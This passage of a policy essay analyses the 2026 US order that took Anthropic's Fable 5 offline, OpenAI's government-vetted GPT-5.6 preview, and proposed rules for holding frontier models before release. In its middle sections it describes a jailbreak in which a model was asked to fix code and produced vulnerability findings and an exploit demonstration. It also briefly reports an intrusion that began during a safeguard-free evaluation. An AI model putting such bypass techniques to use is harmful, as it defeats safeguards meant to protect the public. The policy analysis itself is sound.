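| June 12, Eastern time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Morning | Senior officials meet to discuss Fable 5 |
| About noon | They ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
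| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

Both sides agree that officials wanted the model taken down and that Amodei did not promise to do it. They disagree about whether officials made a request or gave an ultimatum. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had not begged, had only set a deadline, and had given no details of the threat.

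The timing partly supports each side. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m., and the directive arrived almost three hours later, so officials apparently did prefer a voluntary withdrawal. But a company that learns of a national security threat at 1 p.m., without details, has little chance to investigate it by 2:30. Amodei asked for more time and information.

In the directive, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them.

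The restriction on foreigners therefore led to the model's complete withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls for that purpose. That is plausible, because an official told Mitchell that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, and barring only foreign users would not have locked it down.

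### How serious the jailbreak was

According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration.

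Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but she is an outside expert, and her reading fits the test results.

Officials ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, recounts a Semafor report that a group linked to China was suspected of having already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to the model with the company.

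Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control agency, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing center (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

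On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor. Some caution was still reasonable, because officials had about a day to judge whether a small gap in the safeguards was a sign of a larger one, and Anthropic itself considered the model dangerous without safeguards. Officials had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb, and his refusal to pause the model baffled them. But the government has not published anything that explains why it could not wait a few days for Anthropic to answer the report.

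It was also unclear what would end the restriction. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But the official who spoke to Mitchell said its return depended on the government's own defenses, which Anthropic could not fix. In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and when officials had first told Anthropic of their concerns.

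### Why export-control law reached a hosted model

Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, such as chips, software or blueprints. The Export Administration Regulations also apply when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. They treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

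The Commerce Department can extend a license requirement to one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications. He also said that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cites. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

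Both grounds depend on treating the use of a hosted model as an export, which is the weakest part of the government's case. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. According to Mayer Brown, the export-control agency said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the agency power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the agency lacks that power now, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

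The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, then giving access to the model might count as releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. Access apparently doesn't count as releasing the technology just because someone could laboriously extract it.

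The directive's scope was another problem. It covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians, while the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries. The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for interim controls. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

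He was probably right, but the order worked anyway. The Commerce Department could impose the restriction without a judge, whereas the FTC needs one once a waiting period has expired. Anyone who objected had to go to court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Illumina had the same difficulty in Europe, where it won on jurisdiction only after it had given up Grail. Anthropic obeyed within five hours and negotiated rather than wait for a court.

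### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a second letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order made sense for a security measure because the government knew who the Mythos users were.

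*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

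Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assigning staff to help test them. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic describes these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it is not public whether the Commerce Department insisted on any of them.

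Anthropic also joined Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others in starting to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have helped on June 12, when the two sides disagreed about whether a narrow bypass was serious enough to justify a shutdown. But the companies drafting it have an interest in setting a high bar for intervention.

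### GPT-5.6: thirteen days in preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the initial release to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

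OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the strongest version was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, using about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its safety policy, but added that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

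The preview began on June 26. OpenAI's announcement says that the company had told the government which partners were participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies. Axios' account is probably more accurate, because OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release but not that officials would vet every customer. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the model from developers and cyber defenders who needed it.

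CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source confirmed to Mitchell, whose report appeared the next day, that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had little reason to criticize the officials that day, but if the changes were real, the extra testing was more than a formality.

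| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government's step | Directive three days after release | Request before release |
| Legal force | License requirement, with penalties | None |
| Access in the meantime | None; listed organizations got Mythos 5 back from June 26 | About 20 companies at first |
| General access | Restored July 1 | July 9 |
| Time without general access | 18 to 19 days | 13 days from the start of the preview |

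If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, the request delayed the full release by 13 days. OpenAI may have chosen some of that delay, since it was prepared for a staggered release. The government was involved for about six weeks in total, including a month of previews and 13 days of further testing, while the June order sets a maximum of 30 days before the partner release.

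Holding a model back also seems to do less damage than withdrawing it. GPT-5.6 had almost no users on June 26, while Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The British member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it went offline. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that when other people control infrastructure, they can shut it off.

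OpenAI's wait resembles a timing agreement in a merger, but there is no sign of a written contract. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission, telling Mitchell that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. If so, OpenAI waited 13 days for an approval that gives it no protection, whereas the law at least sets when merging companies may close.

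### Licensing without a statute

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until the government permits it. Sacks had worked to keep such a system out of the June order, but Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the US has one in practice. He thinks the request to OpenAI showed that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

Officials' statements supported that view. One told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they skipped the voluntary process, according to S&P Global.

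The White House's denial accurately describes the June order, but it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's answer, because a process is not really voluntary when there is a threatened penalty for skipping it. For the most capable models, "de facto licensing" was a fair description of June and July 2026. Weaker models faced no such demand, and officials said they did not consider the other models then on the market comparable threats.

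But unlike real licensing, the process gave companies no published standard to meet, no deadline for an answer and no decision they could rely on or appeal. Transformer calls it "the worst version" of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the release, but accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement on the night of the shutdown, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

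Others objected to the intervention itself. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. There was some reason to suspect an attack, because in March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, and the later request to OpenAI makes a pure vendetta less likely. Still, Anthropic got an order after its launch rather than the kind of pre-launch request OpenAI received.

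Nolan also reported a more practical criticism from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. That would be a serious problem because officials get most of their information about unreleased models from the companies. If a company that shares its test results and release date can still have its model withdrawn in an afternoon, others may share less. But they may instead share more to avoid the same treatment, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did that summer.

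There is a strong case for some such power, even if this use of it was poor. Far more people attack a model's safeguards after its release than before, so some flaws will appear only then, however good the earlier testing was. A company also has a financial interest in deciding that a flaw is minor. Anthropic was probably right about the Amazon report, but a government that could act only with a company's consent would be unable to overrule one that was wrong. The HSR Act's saving clause meets the same need in merger law.

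The objection is therefore mainly to how the government acted. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Commerce Department could have shown Anthropic its evidence and allowed a few days for a response while keeping the power to act.

### Releases from August to November

Google followed OpenAI's example, saying on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini reports. The White House finished its review framework in August. There is no public record of which models released between August and November went through the review, how long officials had them or what changes they asked for. There is also no sign of another directive like the one to Anthropic.

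The gap exists mainly because the framework is secret. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked in October whether the framework also prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could no longer test American models before release. The institute tested Fable 5 before its release and was the only outside tester that Anthropic credited with progress toward a universal jailbreak.

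The leading developers probably submitted their most capable models. Anthropic had promised to, OpenAI had already done so, and all of them had heard Kessler's warning. But outsiders can't tell whether a smooth release in the autumn means that officials tested the model and were satisfied, that they ran out of time, or that they never considered it covered.

The rules were also still changing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers in late October. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed also requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models, which would give officials a view of a model long before its developer was considering a release date.

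## What it would mean to release a frontier AI model with a review still open

No American statute requires an AI developer to wait for a government review before releasing a model, so no developer has yet released one after a legal waiting period expired. If Congress created such a waiting period, the merger cases would be the best guide to what might follow. The two AI releases of June 2026 give some early evidence of how releasing a model differs from closing a merger.

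| Case | What the government's silence meant | Who acted later | What they could undo | Who bore the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB&I | The wait ended before the FTC began investigating | FTC | Part of the deal, after almost eight years | Probably tank customers |
| Illumina | No bar in the US, a full bar in the EU | FTC and European Commission | The ownership, not the spending | Illumina's shareholders |
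| Parker-Hannifin | DOJ had missed the overlap | DOJ | The overlap | Parker-Hannifin, slightly |
| Facebook | The FTC had looked and stopped | FTC (the states were too late) | Nothing so far | Meta, in legal costs |
| Nexstar | DOJ had let the deal go ahead | States and DirecTV | Most of the integration, before it began | Nexstar so far |
| Paramount | The wait ended months before DOJ finished | States | Nothing, as they sued before closing | Paramount, in fees and channels |
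| Fable 5 | Officials had not objected to the launch date | Commerce Department | Public access, within hours | Anthropic and its users |
| GPT-5.6 | Officials spoke up before the release | White House offices | Little, with so few users | OpenAI and customers outside the preview |

In the American merger cases, the government's silence did not settle the matter. But when an agency misses a problem with a merger, customers can sometimes point it out, as Clarcor's apparently did. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder for outsiders to notice, and even the developer may not know about it until someone tests for it.

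States and customers can challenge a merger, but no federal AI statute gives them a right to have an AI model withdrawn. However, merger challenges are much slower than the Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5.

The buyers that closed early were also risking mostly their own money. Illumina's shareholders bore nearly all of its $9 billion loss, though CB&I's customers may have overpaid for tanks. A dangerous AI model could injure people who never used it or invested in it, so a developer's willingness to take the risk is much weaker evidence than a buyer's that the risk is worth taking.

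### A 30-day hold that runs out

Suppose Congress required developers to submit each new frontier model to the government and hold it back for 30 days. A developer submits one on March 1, 2027, and the hold ends on March 31. By then, government testers have found nothing alarming about the model's hacking ability, but they need another 30 days to finish testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer may still release the model on April 1 because the hold has ended.

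The results of the finished tests don't predict the results of the unfinished ones. The testers may be late because they are short of staff, because the developer was slow to give them access, or because an early result worried them enough to look further. Only the last is a sign of danger, and the developer may not know which reason applies. Congress could deal with slow access as the HSR Act deals with second requests, by starting the clock only when the developer has handed over what the testers need.

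An unreleased model can still cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI took responsibility for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion began during an internal evaluation, so a hold on public release would not have prevented it. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the company had deliberately left safeguards off for that evaluation.

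### A hosted model

If the developer releases the model only as a service on its own servers and the testers find a serious danger on April 20, the developer can shut the model down that day. This is far easier than separating two merged companies.

But a shutdown only prevents future use. Someone who has already learned how to make a pathogen, or obtained code that exploits a flaw in hospital software, still has it. A rival developer that has saved millions of the model's answers can still train on them. A shutdown on April 20 might prevent most of the damage from fraud that builds up over months. But the unfinished tests in this example concern biological weapons, and there a shutdown could come too late because one person might need only one good answer.

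Users also come to depend on a model. By April 20, hospitals and companies may have built it into their work, and officials may hesitate to switch it off even if they would readily have delayed its launch.

### A limited preview

The developer could instead offer the hosted model to 20 chosen companies on April 1 and wait for the tests before opening it to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the preview was a real restriction.

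A limited preview works somewhat like the hold-separate order in the Nexstar case, because part of the release goes ahead while the steps hardest to reverse have to wait. The developer knows who has access, can log what they ask, and can require them by contract to report problems.

Releasing a model only to selected partners gives weak evidence that it is safe. Banks and hospitals have little reason to attack the safeguards, so a month without incidents at 20 of them reveals little about what a million strangers would try. An outsider could also steal a partner's login. The partners gain an advantage over their competitors, which makes being chosen valuable.

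### Open weights

If the developer publishes the model's weights on April 1, the release cannot in practice be undone. An order on April 20 could make the developer take the files off its own site, but other people would keep their copies. They could also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how hard this is to solve by legislation. Its emergency orders would cover modified versions of a model, including fine-tuned ones, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An order would apparently not apply to someone who had downloaded the weights independently.

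There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can study the model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, and no government can cut users off overnight, as happened with Fable 5. If a comparable open model is already available, holding this one back achieves little. The first two are reasons to publish eventually, but not to publish on April 1 rather than May 1. Most of the benefits would remain after a month's delay, but nobody could undo a mistaken release. The developer could offer a hosted version first and publish the weights once the tests are complete.

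### The developer's choice, with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that waiting another 30 days costs the developer $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. If it releases the model now and the government later forces it to withdraw, it loses $2 billion in refunds, broken contracts and departing customers. Let *q* be the probability of a forced withdrawal, and assume that waiting would remove this risk. In millions of dollars, releasing now is cheaper for the developer if

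*q* × 2,000 < 300

or if *q* is below 15 percent.

Waiting would seldom remove all the risk, because people find some flaws only after release. If waiting cut the probability of withdrawal from 20 percent to 10 percent, it would save the developer $200 million on average but cost $300 million. The developer would come out ahead on average only if waiting lowered the probability by more than 15 percentage points.

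Now add a 1 percent chance that the model, if released in full on April 1, causes $50 billion of harm to other people, and suppose that finishing the tests would prevent it. The expected harm is

0.01 × 50,000 = 500

or $500 million. Waiting is then better for society even if there is no chance of a forced withdrawal, because it costs $300 million and avoids $500 million. The developer would still release at any *q* below 15 percent, since the harm falls on others.

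A limited preview can have a lower expected cost than either. Suppose the partners pay $3 million a day, which cuts the cost of the delay to $210 million, and restricting access reduces the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent. If *q* is 5 percent for a full release and zero for a preview, the expected costs are as follows.

| Choice on April 1 | Cost to the developer | Harm to others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
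| Full hosted release | $100 million | $500 million | $600 million |
| Limited preview | $210 million | $50 million | $260 million |
| Wait 30 days | $300 million | none | $300 million |

The developer's cheapest choice is the worst one for society.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If forced withdrawal is ignored, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests have at least a 60 percent chance of catching the danger. If users lose more than about $6.7 million a day from the delay, even a perfect test doesn't justify waiting. The 1 percent probability is the least certain assumption, because nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1 percent from 0.5 percent. At 0.5 percent, the expected harm falls to $250 million and a full release becomes better for society, again without counting forced withdrawal.

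Making the developer pay for the harm would bring its interests closer to society's, but only up to the amount it can afford. If paying more than $20 billion would bankrupt it, a 1 percent chance of disaster has an expected cost to it of $200 million rather than $500 million. It would still release the model if *q* were below 5 percent.

### What a warning letter would change

Suppose the regulator writes to the developer on March 31 that its tests are unfinished and that the developer would be releasing the model at its own risk. Like the FTC's letters, this letter would not change the developer's legal position. It might change the developer's estimate of *q*, depending on who else gets such a letter.

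To continue with invented figures, say that 5 percent of models released with an open review end in a forced withdrawal. If the regulator sends the same letter to every developer whose tests are unfinished, the letter contains no new information and *q* stays at 5 percent. If it sends letters in 80 percent of the cases that later end in withdrawal and only 20 percent of the others, a recipient's risk is

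(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

which is high enough for waiting to pay.

The drawback of sending letters selectively is that developers can also draw conclusions from not getting one. A developer that got no letter could estimate its risk at about 1.3 percent and treat the silence as a kind of clearance, which the FTC told companies not to do.

If the regulator rarely follows up, the letter won't change the developer's decision. If it follows up 3 percent of the time, the upper bound for the FTC's letters, the expected cost of withdrawal is $60 million, a fifth of the cost of waiting. An AI regulator might follow up more often because shutting down a hosted model is much quicker than breaking up a company, but developers would soon learn how often it did.

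In a later lawsuit, a letter would still be evidence that the developer knew about the unfinished tests, and insurers or large customers might ask whether it had received one. A letter would be most useful if it named the unfinished test, a kind of detail the FTC's form letter lacked. The developer could then run its own version, or block the relevant kind of request until the result came in.

### Five rules for the end of the hold

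Congress could copy the HSR Act and let the developer release the model while the government keeps its power to act later. This would push the agency to test the most worrying things first, and no developer would have to wait indefinitely because the agency was short of staff.

OpenAI proposed something close to this in June 2026. Its blueprint for a federal law would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before public release. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could "deploy without penalty", and even a finished evaluation could not block a release. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension as one alternative. Her objection is strong where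 a single misuse could be catastrophic, because the power to act after release may then be of little use.

Deemed approval goes further. If the agency doesn't decide in time, the law treats the model as approved, and the government can't later object on grounds it could have raised during the review. This would give developers and their customers certainty, and give the agency a reason to decide on time. But the law would then treat models as safe even if nobody had finished testing them, and an agency might refuse permission on day 29 just to avoid losing its powers. A narrower version would bar only later action based on facts the agency already had, so a newly discovered jailbreak could reopen the case.

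The opposite rule bars release until the agency decides, like the standstill obligation in EU merger law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This is the most protective rule, and it works for open weights because it applies before anyone can download them.

If a developer can't release a model until the government approves it, the agency loses nothing by being slow, and the developer may have no decision to appeal while its application goes unanswered. Officials could also use delay for political ends. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration with control over releases could hold up one company's model while letting a competitor release, or give one political party's national committee early access before an election. It warns that the administration could also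 secretly demand changes to a model's outputs. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank is a critic of the Trump administration, but a secret process with no deadline would make them hard to detect under any president.

Congress could instead let the bar on release expire after the 30 days unless a court extends it. Officials would have to give reasons, and an independent judge would hear both sides. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge before blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

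That standard would be a poor fit for an unfinished review, because an agency that hasn't completed its tests can hardly prove that the danger is imminent. It would lose the cases in which it most needed time. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its proposals sensible but said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

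Under a better standard for an extension, a judge would decide whether a particular test is unfinished, whether it could reveal a serious danger, and how many more days the agency needs. The judge would not have to rule on whether the model is dangerous, but would still need to see classified evidence within days.

The last option is a limited preview until the review closes. The developer earns some money, network defenders can start using the model, and the model remains easy to withdraw. This was the best outcome for society on the invented figures. But an agency could let the preview drag on for months, and whoever picks the partners can do favors. A small developer without large business customers might earn nothing from a preview. The rule also works for open weights only if the preview is hosted.

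The rule should probably depend on how the model is released. For hosted models, a preview with a fixed end date seems best. The developer would choose the partners under published criteria, and a court could grant one short extension. For open weights, the bar on release should last until the tests are complete, because no power used after release can make up for a mistake. That bar still needs a deadline for the agency and a right to go to court if the agency misses it.

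### What European law already allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Notification doesn't start a waiting period, so the Commission has no deadline to respond, and a lack of response doesn't mean it has cleared the model.

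The Commission's main powers apply after release. It can evaluate a model under Article 92, and under Article 93 it can request that the developer reduce a systemic risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines took effect on August 2, 2026.

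Article 93 also lets the Commission give a developer limited finality. If the developer promises measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promises binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This requires a decision by the Commission and never happens just because time has passed.

The rules cover open-weight models that pose a systemic risk, but a recall would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded. The fine would also deter companies less than under EU merger law, where fines can reach 10 percent of turnover and a standstill obligation applies from the start.

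### What the bills in Congress would do

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has no waiting period. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. Large developers would also have to hire licensed private auditors. A supportive article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an auditor found too dangerous. The official summary mentions injunctions only for violations, so it is doubtful whether a developer that had filed its report and followed its own safety rules could face one just because tests were unfinished.

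Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary direct power to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are much the same as those in Anthropic's later draft. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before the government had finished its technical assessment. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

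In the hypothetical case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on April 1 if the early results pointed to such a danger. The tests merely being late would not be enough. The order would last at most 45 days, which is long enough to finish 30 days of testing:

| Time after the order | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Day 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| Day 40 | Latest date for the Secretary's decision if it asked on day 10 |
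| Day 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Unlike under the HSR Act, the government could lose some of its power by failing to act in time. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. If the 45 days ran out with no decision, the Secretary could no longer stop the model on the evidence already in hand.

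The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could then no longer cite such a risk to issue another directive like the one against Fable 5. They might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as use by a foreign military.

The bill only partly protects against political misuse, because until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Using the invented figures, 45 days off the market would cost the developer $450 million, more than if it had waited to release the model. The civil penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day for each violation, which only matches what that developer would earn by staying on the market. The threat of up to ten years in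 prison for willful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would be of less use when a review is unfinished. Its sponsors say it would let the Homeland Security Secretary order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the bill requires the Secretary to determine first that an incident has already occurred, such as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage or a loss of control. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so even a finished government test with an alarming result would not be enough for an emergency order.

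A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order within 48 hours. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the law would treat the request as refused and the developer would have to go to court. By contrast, if the government hasn't acted by the end of an HSR waiting period, the company is free to close. The bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only published weights would apparently fall outside it. Homeland Security could change that definition by rule.

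Newer proposals would have the government do more of its work before a model is released. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

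| | Wait before release? | Who can stop a model | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (in force) | No | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate |
| Great American AI Act draft | No | A court, at an attorney general's request | After a violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Homeland Security Secretary | After an incident |
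| MONITOR Act | Yes, until approval | New Commerce Department regulator | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, for testing | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger |

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

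Even if the draft SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but until the other measures took effect, the government would probably have to rely on voluntary testing to know when to stop one.
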